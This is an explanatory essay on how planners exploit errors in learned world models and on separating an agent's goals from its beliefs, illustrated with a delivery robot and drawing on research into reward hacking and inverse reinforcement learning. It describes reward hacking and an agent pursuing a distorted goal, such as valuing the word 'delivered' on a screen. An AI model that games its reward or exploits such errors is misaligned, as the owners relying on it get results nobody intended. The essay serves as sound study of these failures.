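Errors in a world model can lead a planner to choose a bad plan even if nobody filtered the model's data or trained it to be optimistic. Suppose the robot's model covers 100 roads and is exactly right about 99 of them, none of which gets every parcel delivered on time. The last road is a dead end where every parcel gets lost, but the model predicts that every parcel sent there will arrive on time. A robot that picks the road with the best predicted result will choose the dead end every day. This is model exploitation, in which a planner chooses a plan because the model is wrong about it. Zidan and colleagues call it a central concern for agents that learn inside a world model.

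### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner can overestimate the plan it chooses even if its model's errors don't lean towards success. Suppose three roads each deliver 50% of parcels on time, and the robot estimates each rate from 25 trips. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. But the robot picks the road with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such estimates averages about 58%. With 30 roads, it averages about 70%. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if none of the estimates is biased.

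If the roads are equally good, this does the robot no harm. If they differ, it sometimes also picks the wrong road. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave results for three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. The wrong option had the highest estimate 27% of the time, and the chosen option's true value fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 they had originally reported.

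A planner makes the problem worse by comparing many plans. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 plans. If all were equally good and the errors were independent, the planner would overestimate the best-looking plan by about 3.2 standard deviations. Real plans share steps, so their errors are partly shared.

The search also favours plans for which the model's estimates are unreliable. A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labelled correctly. The other nine each held 45, but their labels could be wrong by almost 20 in either direction, and one was labelled 60. Anyone who trusted the labels would have taken that box and got 45 coins instead of 50.

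Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge. If on-time rates in the city average 50% with a standard deviation of ten points, an estimate of 70% with the same standard deviation should come down to 60%. This helps only if the robot has a reasonable idea of how wrong its estimates might be. A robot that is sure about the dead end will barely adjust its estimate.

### Two models that rank policies differently

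Overestimating a plan does harm only if it changes what the robot chooses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation in terms of rankings. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns if $T$ is the transition function. The true function $T$ and a learned model $\hat T$ are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

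$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

A single reversed pair is enough, but a tie on either side doesn't count.

The definition is modelled on one for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on an imperfect reward while doing badly at what its designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values the rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, though it gives different scores to some outcomes the owner values equally. A reward that counts only the attic does reverse the ranking, because it places cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

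### Large sets of policies

Suppose the city also has a ring road on which every parcel arrives late, but the model puts the chance of losing a parcel there at 40%. With the usual utilities, the policies have these values:

| Policy | True value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ring road | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Shortcut | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main road with probability 60%, otherwise shortcut | 0.55 | 0.55 |

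The model ranks the three roads correctly, but it ranks the ring road below the gamble in the last row, although the ring road is better.

Skalse and colleagues use this kind of mixture in a general argument about rewards, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies it to transition functions, covering policies that may vary over time. Suppose a model never reverses the true order of two policies, and that neither the model nor the true transition function makes all policies equally good. Then some policy is best according to both, and another is worst according to both. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of these two policies to follow from then on. As the chance of choosing the best policy rises from 0 to 1, the value of the mixture rises steadily, both in reality and in the model.

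Every other policy therefore ties with one mixture in reality and one in the model. The ring road ties with an 80% chance of the main road in reality and with about 43% in the model. For any chance between those two, such as 60%, the model reverses the true ranking of the ring road and the mixture. To avoid reversals, the two tying mixtures must be the same for every policy, so the model must rank all policies exactly as the true transition function does.

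This argument doesn't work for stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities whenever the agent is in a given state. In a corridor, an agent that tosses one coin and then keeps going left or right will reach an end, while an agent that tosses a new coin at every step will wander about. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a different proof for these policies:

- Suppose some small adjustment to a policy's action probabilities would raise its true value but lower its value in the model. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction then give a reversed pair.
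- If no such adjustment exists anywhere in some region of policies, the model and reality agree throughout that region about which adjustments are improvements.
- A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. Functions of this kind are so rigid that agreement in one small region forces the two rankings to agree everywhere.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves some room to adjust all the action probabilities independently. This includes the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. Considering only policies that are almost deterministic doesn't avoid it either.

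But a reversed pair may never affect what an agent does. In the table, the robot takes the main road whether it uses the true odds or the model's, and it has no reason to consider the gamble. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### A short list of policies

One could exclude such gambles by limiting the robot to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that, for nearly any such list and any reward function, there is an imperfect but harmless reward function that ranks the policies differently without reversing a pair or making them all equal. They find it by gradually changing the original reward towards its opposite and stopping at the first tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their theorem left out. If the list contains only two policies and mixtures of them,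 all the policies tie at once and the guarantee fails.

No such guarantee exists for transition functions. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start at the north or the south depot, and gets a reward of 1 whenever it takes the red road from the north or the blue road from the south. Its list has three policies: always take the rewarded road, never take it, or always take the red road. Always taking the rewarded road is best and never taking it is worst, wherever the roads lead. Every transition function therefore gives the same ranking, so none can differ harmlessly from the true one.

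The robot is safe in this example because even a very inaccurate model ranks its policies correctly. A short list of policies does not always protect it. If the model predicted that parcels sent by the ring road always arrived on time, the robot would choose that road over the main road, and every parcel would be late. Nobody has yet found a simple condition that distinguishes safe lists from unsafe ones, but a modeller with a short list can test every policy.

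### Wrong models and wrong rewards

If a model ranks two policies in the wrong order, one can construct a reward function that ranks them in the same wrong order in the real world. The new reward for taking an action in a state is how often the policy that the model wrongly ranks higher really does so, minus how often the other policy does. In this sense, every case of model exploitation is also a case of reward hacking. But the result is weaker than it sounds, because changing the sign of the original reward would also reverse the ranking of that pair.

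A wrong reward function can cause reversals that a wrong model can't. Suppose one function rewards the robot for each red road it takes and another rewards it for each blue road. The two functions give opposite rankings of always taking red roads and always taking blue ones. But if the reward is for red roads, no mistake about where the roads lead can change the ranking of those two policies.

### How far ahead it is safe to plan

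Since small reversals may not matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers reversals of more than some amount $\varepsilon$. One policy must really be better by more than $\varepsilon$, and the model must rank the other higher by more than $\varepsilon$. Assume that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in any state and for any action, measured as the greatest difference between the true and predicted probability of any set of next states. If the agent discounts the future by $\gamma$ per step, its effective horizon is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to it. The model can then misjudge the value of a policy by at most

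$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

A reversal of more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions requires the errors for the two policies to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$, which holds for every horizon up to

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

When $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula for the safe horizon simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The safe horizon is therefore 11 steps when $\delta = 0.01$, and planning 101 steps ahead would require $\delta$ to be no more than 0.0001, or 0.01%.

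A simple case shows why the limit can't be any higher. A robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down. One brand of oil keeps it running forever, while another gives it a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, and the model swaps the two brands. With a horizon of 11, the good oil is actually worth 11 and the bad oil 10, so the model reverses a difference of exactly 1. With a horizon of 100, they are worth 100 and about 50, so the same 1% error reverses a difference of about 50.

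Most models are safer than this worst case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two examples with a horizon of 10, in which the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, but the theorem could rule out only reversals above 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. The guarantee is also hard to use because $\delta$ depends on the model's worst prediction. A model that is completely wrong about one dead end has $\delta = 1$ and, for $\varepsilon = 1$, a safe horizon of two steps, even if the robot never goes near the dead end.

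Planners that look a short way ahead and replan often seem to cope well with model errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning were the reason. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether planners that follow the model's gradients exploit its errors more than planners that sample plans at random. A purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic at horizons of 20 and 30 steps, but the tests found no evidence of extra exploitation when the planner combined gradients with sampling. Both papers tested only plans that the agent carried out, so they could detect overestimates but not a better plan that the model had undervalued.

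### The size of an error and its effect

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, construct two examples that separate the size of an error from its effect on decisions. Both are easy to adapt to the delivery robot:

- One road delivers 50% of parcels on time. Another delivers 49.9%, but the model predicts 50.1%. An error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the ranking, and an even smaller error would do so if the roads were closer.
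- The model gives the right odds for every parcel, but it always predicts that a light on the robot will be on when it is off. The predicted next state never occurs, so the error is as large as possible. Every policy still has the correct value, because the light doesn't affect deliveries.

The mistake in the first example loses only one parcel in a thousand. Small errors cause large losses when their effects build up over many steps, as they did with the oil.

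Average prediction accuracy is therefore the wrong test for a model that a planner will use. In the opening example, the model was right about 99% of roads, but the planner using it lost every parcel. The average gives errors about the light the same weight as errors about parcels, and it covers only the situations in the test data, while the planner may seek out others.

Zhu and colleagues instead have their agent switch from its usual behaviour to a new plan only if the predicted advantage exceeds the sum of two bounds, one on the model's error and one on the error in estimating that advantage. If the bounds add up to five percentage points, the robot takes a road that the model predicts is ten points better, but not one that it predicts is two points better. In small simulated worlds, this rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests.

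They also tested the rule on Llama 3.1 (8B), using a second language model as the world model to suggest changes to how Llama used software tools. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama completed 63% of tasks alone, 51% when it accepted every suggestion, and 92% with the rule. But the bounds come from earlier cases, so they are less reliable for a plan unlike any the developers have checked.

### Repairing the model by asking people

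Developers can also try to correct the model where it is most likely to be wrong. Collecting more data there may be expensive or dangerous, but people can often spot an impossible event without knowing how to do the task. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose using such judgements to train the transition function directly:

1. Train three versions of the model and find the states where their predictions disagree most.
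2. Generate pairs of imagined transitions, mostly from those states.
3. Ask which transition in each pair is more realistic.
4. Train the model to give the chosen transition a higher probability relative to the other, then repeat.

For a single step, the method treats the chance that a person will choose transition $x$ over $y$ as

$$\frac{\hat T(x)}{\hat T(x)+\hat T(y)}$$

Suppose a model of a maze gives a 60% chance that the agent passes through a wall and a 20% chance that it stops. The formula then predicts that people will choose passing through the wall over stopping 75% of the time. When they choose stopping, training shifts the model's odds towards stopping.

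Someone comparing an agent's attempts has to be asked which is more realistic. For example, an agent might reach the exit in three steps by going through a wall in one attempt, and in seven by walking round it in another. If asked which attempt was better, the person might choose the three-step route and make the error in the model worse.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the method on mazes, with 1,600 answers for each model. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly.

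| Maze | Before repair | Questions about random states | Questions about uncertain states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 answers about random states increased the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while answers about uncertain states reduced it to 0.026. But in two control tasks with continuous movement, questions about random states gave lower errors than questions about uncertain ones when training made many small updates. Building a model from scratch with preferences also takes many answers. Bhamidipaty and colleagues used a million to match or beat models trained on 1,000 observed transitions.

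The answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so the results don't show how well the method works with people. People would notice a robot passing through a wall, but they couldn't tell from comparing single trips that the shortcut works 10% of the time rather than 45%, because success and failure both look realistic. The method may also miss mistakes that all three versions of the model share, since it looks for disagreement among them.

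Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but did not test whether the repaired models ranked policies correctly. In the largest maze, the model still got about 5% of transitions wrong after the repair. If even one of those errors lets the planner pass through a wall, a planner looking for the shortest route may choose a path that doesn't exist.

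## Separating an agent's goal from its model of the world

As the first section noted, a robot may take the shortcut because it has a bad map or because it doesn't mind losing parcels. Suppose there is one robot of each kind:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the shortcut is on time | 90% | 10% |
| Utility of on time | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of late | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Utility of lost | 0 | 0.85 |
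| Expected utility of the main road | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected utility of the shortcut | 0.90 | 0.865 |

Robot A shares its owner's goal but has a bad map. Robot B has an accurate map but would rather lose a parcel than deliver it late. The owner can tell them apart by offering each a choice between a parcel that will certainly be late and one that will certainly be lost. Robot A picks the late parcel and Robot B picks the lost one. Their maps don't affect the choice because both outcomes are certain, so the difference comes from their goals.

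The owner can also measure what each robot believes about the shortcut by offering it a choice between the shortcut and a gamble with known odds of arriving on time or getting lost. Robot A is indifferent when the gamble has a 90% chance of arriving on time, and Robot B when it has a 10% chance. Both tests require the robot to believe what the owner tells it and the owner to set up the choices. Someone who only watches the robots drive has much less evidence.

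### When we know one half

An observer who already knows an agent's goal can often work out its beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that inferred how professional tennis players think serve direction affects their chance of winning. The researchers could do this because they reasonably assumed that a player wants to win the game, and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take.

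Inferring an agent's goal when its beliefs are known is harder, because different rewards can produce the same choices. Methods that infer a reward function from behaviour, usually called inverse reinforcement learning, all face this problem. Suppose a robot at a depot turns left to reach Mill Street or right to reach Canal Street, and then makes a delivery.

| Reward for | First function | Second function |
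|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | 2 |
| Turning right | 0 | 0 |
| Delivering in Mill Street | 3 | 1 |
| Delivering in Canal Street | 2 | 2 |

Under both functions, turning left earns 3 in total and turning right earns 2. The second function differs only in giving part of the Mill Street reward earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that even unlimited data from one environment cannot rule out changes of this kind, in which each state has a number that the agent gains on entering it and loses on leaving.

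Observing the robot in a second environment can help show which reward function it has. If roadworks swap the two turnings, so that left leads to Canal Street, a robot with the first function turns right and earns 3 instead of 2, while one with the second function turns left and earns 4 instead of 1. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observing an agent in two environments whose transition functions differ enough can determine its rewards up to a constant. But the observer has to know what the robot believes in both environments, because a robot that hasn't noticed the roadworks will turn left whichever function it has.

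### Goals that vary with the state

Savage's theorem seems to avoid this problem, since it derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose the shortcut works when the ground is dry and fails when it is wet, so Robot A thinks there is a 90% chance that the ground is dry. Another robot puts that chance at 10%, but multiplies all its utilities by nine on dry days and divides them by nine on wet ones. If an act leads to $x$ on dry ground and $y$ on wet ground, this robot values it at

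$$0.1 \times 9\,u(x) + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9}\,u(y) = 0.9\,u(x) + 0.1\,u(y)$$

which is exactly what Robot A would calculate. The two robots rank every act in the same order. Both prefer late to lost, and the gamble at known odds would suggest that both put the chance of dry ground at 90%. The same trick works for any other probabilities, provided that neither robot rules out a state the other considers possible.

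The owner could tell these robots apart by letting each rescue one of two late parcels, one on a day it knows to be dry and the other on a day it knows to be wet. Robot A would be indifferent, but the other robot would rescue the dry-day parcel. Savage's acts don't include such choices, because an act never lets the agent choose the state.

Economists have also written axioms for agents whose utilities vary with the state. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two such systems. One, from 1983, requires the modeller to pick an extra probability distribution arbitrarily, so it doesn't guarantee a unique set of probabilities for the agent. The other, which Edi Karni and David Schmeidler first designed in 1981, does guarantee this. However, the probabilities it assigns may differ from those of a standard theorem like Savage's, even when the agent's preferences look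 the same in every state.

### A strange goal or a bad planner

Unlike the earlier robots, Robot C has a planner that always picks the option it ranks lowest. Its map is accurate, and its goal is the reverse of Robot B's, with utilities of −1 for on time, −0.7 for late and −0.85 for lost. It scores the main road at −0.85 and the shortcut at −0.865, so it takes the shortcut. Given a choice between a delivery that is certain to be late and one that is certain to be lost, it picks the lost one. Robots B and C make the same choice in every situation, although B ranks on-time delivery highest and C ranks it lowest.

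In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. An observer could therefore know the environment and the whole policy perfectly and still learn nothing about the reward. Whatever the observer then does to help the agent, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

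The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and show that this doesn't help. Consider again the robot in a city with 20 roads, whose map, planner and goal fit into ten kilobytes. A program that runs those ten kilobytes can produce the robot's whole policy, so nobody needs to store the 131-kilobyte table of its choices. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of these explanations:

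- The robot wants nothing, and its planner ignores rewards and always follows this policy.
- The robot gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The robot gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever the policy does, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The utility function that rewards a robot for whatever it does is therefore only slightly more complex than the sensible explanation, if we measure the planner and the goal together. Reversing the signs of both also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish Robot B from Robot C. Even when we find a compact explanation of the behaviour, we can't tell from its simplicity which part is the goal.

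The proof assumes a programming language in which these steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a human being is much more complex than the trivial ones. Their evidence is that human biases are detailed. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reasonable and trivial accounts are still nearly equal in simplicity.

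In physics, such a tie wouldn't matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. The same is true of Robots B and C if we only want to predict them. But someone who builds a new machine to carry out the robots' wishes has to decide whether it should deliver parcels on time.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable planner, because observation can't supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal for inferring a person's goal, assumes that the person is fairly good at getting what they want. It favours utility functions that are simple and by which a random policy would rarely do better than the person. How to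 weigh these two criteria is a further choice, which the proposal suggests tuning on simple agents.

It is reasonable to assume that a delivery robot plans competently, and this assumption rules out Robot C. It doesn't rule out a reward for doing whatever the policy does, because a robot with that goal is perfectly competent. To exclude that reward, the modeller also has to assume that the goal concerns something like parcels.

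### Recovering a model from a competent agent

The problem becomes easier if the agent accepts goals from outside, because the observer then knows what it is trying to do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the policy of an agent that is good at enough goals determines an approximate transition function. Their result completes a set of three problems:

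| What we know | What we work out | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and world model | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goal | World model | The method of Richens and colleagues |

In this method, the agent chooses between two predictions. Suppose the owner tells a robot to send 100 parcels by the shortcut, returning to the depot each time. The robot succeeds if it first turns left and at most $r$ parcels arrive on time, or if it first turns right and more than $r$ do. A robot that knows the true odds turns right when $r$ is 0 and left when $r$ is 99. It switches when $r$ is about 10, so the owner can learn that the shortcut works about 10% of the time without asking the robot what it believes.

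Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for some failure. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving any of them must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The policy then determines an estimate $\hat T$ of every transition probability $T$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat T - T| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

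For the shortcut, $T = 0.1$. If an agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most six percentage points. With up to 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.6 points. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does reasonably well on very long tasks.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the chance of hitting a cyclist is 0.1%, the first of these agents could be wrong by about 0.63 percentage points, six times the true figure. Someone extracting the model to check whether a robot is safe would probably care most about such rare events.

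The proof also relies on several assumptions about the agent and its surroundings:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.
- It has at least two actions and doesn't randomise.

The agent doesn't have to satisfy Savage's axioms or the VNM axioms, and the proof needs only a small set of the possible goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method on agents in random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as agents learned to handle longer goals.

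Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that only has to achieve a goal with its next action needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A robot making a single delivery will choose the main road over the alternative whether their chances of success are 50% and 10% or 99% and 98%, respectively. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing the policy of an agent that is optimal for such immediate goals does not usefully narrow down any single transition probability.

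The theorem doesn't cover Robot A either, because it concerns agents that actually succeed. Robot A would bet on more than 50 parcels arriving by the shortcut and almost always fail. Richens and colleagues describe a variant which assumes that the agent would do well if its own model were true. Robot A would then switch when $r$ is about 90, and the method would recover its mistaken belief instead of the true odds. But this variant also assumes that the agent has a model and mostly acts on it.

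### Other environments and single goals

An agent can also reveal its model by adapting to changes in its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in which the agent has one known goal and someone tells it which part of the world has changed. If it keeps choosing nearly the best policy, its behaviour reveals what causes what. A thermostat would fail this test because it controls the temperature only while the heating works as usual.

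Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a warning light on the shortcut comes on whenever the road is wet. A robot can plan for any goal if it knows how often the two occur together. If somebody switches the light off by hand, the robot also has to know that the light doesn't make the road wet.

When an agent's behaviour is consistent with several models, we can still narrow down what it might do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent will act in an environment where nobody has observed it, assuming that a world model guides its behaviour.

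An agent with only one goal needs to know much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much we learn about an unknown environment when we find out which policy is best in it. If there are $N$ states and $m$ actions, the answer is exactly

$$N \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

The reason is a symmetry between actions. If we swap what two actions do in some state, the best policy swaps them too. Someone who knows nothing about the environment must therefore consider each of the $m^N$ policies that pick one action in each state equally likely to be the best. Ties are so rare that they don't affect the answer. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state, whether the agent adds up its rewards, discounts them or averages them over time.

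In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the world takes 1,900 separate probabilities. Most of the transition function is therefore irrelevant to any single goal. Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything, has no memory and is exactly optimal, and leave nearly optimal agents for future work.

These 46 bits are not necessarily a world model. The information comes from the policy together with the fact that it is optimal for a known reward. A robot whose manufacturer had guessed the best action in every state would yield the same number of bits, even if it contained only a list of 20 actions.

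### Goals with no separate place

Even the stronger result of Richens and colleagues shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. The agent might not plan with that information or store it in one place. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* asks instead for a theorem about internal structure, showing that a system which reliably steers distant parts of the world contains two components mostly isolated from everything else. One is a search process that takes in a goal and returns a plan, and the other is a world model that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process.

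A reader of the essay described an agent that doesn't separate its goal from its model of the world. It starts with a rough plan and samples many possible world models. It adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, giving more weight to models that fit its observations better, and then repeats the process with new samples. The agent should end up with the same plan as one that first works out what to believe and then decides what to do, though it may need more computation. But a search of its memory would not find a model that represents its overall beliefs. The reader suggested that the most efficient agents might still have separate parts, which would be useful to prove.

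Engineers can design an agent so that its goal is separate from its model of the world. *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes training a world model only to predict observations, then adding a utility function that scores the model's internal states and a search procedure that looks for actions with high scores. In principle, developers could replace the utility function without changing the rest. According to the paper, a system trained as a whole may become more capable because its parts can adapt to each other, but a modular system could learn from less data.

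The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that even in a modular design, the goal will depend on the model. Suppose the owner wants to write "parcels at customers' doors" into a robot by hand. There are two places to attach the rule:

- If it scores what the robot's camera sees, a delivered parcel stops counting as soon as the robot looks away. The robot may do best by staring at parcels instead of delivering more, and a new camera could break the rule entirely.
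- If it scores the robot's internal picture of the world, the parcel still counts when it is out of sight. But the owner has to know in advance how the robot will represent parcels and doors, and further learning may change that representation.

Millidge concludes that developers will have to train the utility function on examples, so it will use concepts that the world model has learned. In the earlier sections, the delivery robot's owner could load a new map without changing the goal. But if the goal refers to patterns inside the old map, replacing the map may change what the goal means or make it meaningless.

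Millidge is fairly optimistic that a learned goal will carry over to new situations about as well as the rest of the system, since both come from the same kind of training. Millidge also argues that a planner that pushes the goal too far from its training examples would act incoherently and so be less effective. Critics doubt this second claim because a planner can pursue a distorted utility function consistently. The robot might then work efficiently towards something nobody intended. That seems more likely than incoherence when the distortion is simple, such as valuing the word "delivered" on a screen.

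If a system's goal isn't separate from the rest of the system, its owner can't locate the goal to read it, can't check it without testing the whole system's behaviour, and can't replace it without retraining parts that also hold knowledge or plans.

One might hope to recover the goal by fitting a short utility function to the whole network. But a function can summarise a network's behaviour without describing anything the system wants. Suppose a network computes the output $f(x)$ from an input $x$, and define

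$$E(x,y) = (y-f(x))^2$$

The network always produces the $y$ that minimises $E$, and $E$ is hardly longer than the network itself. But saying that the network minimises $E$ only means that it produces its own output. Some AI researchers make this objection about language models. A compact function of a model's weights and internal activity might predict every word the model produces without revealing what a character it is playing wants, because the function isn't about the things that character cares about.

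This doesn't make the search for goals pointless, since one system can have accurate descriptions at several levels. We predict people's behaviour from their interest in money or prestige, even though a theory of neurons might also predict it. A better test of a proposed goal is to change it. If researchers think they have found the part of a robot that represents the customer's door, they can edit it to represent the neighbour's. The robot should then take parcels to the neighbour from any starting point, and find another route when a road is closed. If it just stops working, they have probably found something the robot needs to function, but not its goal.
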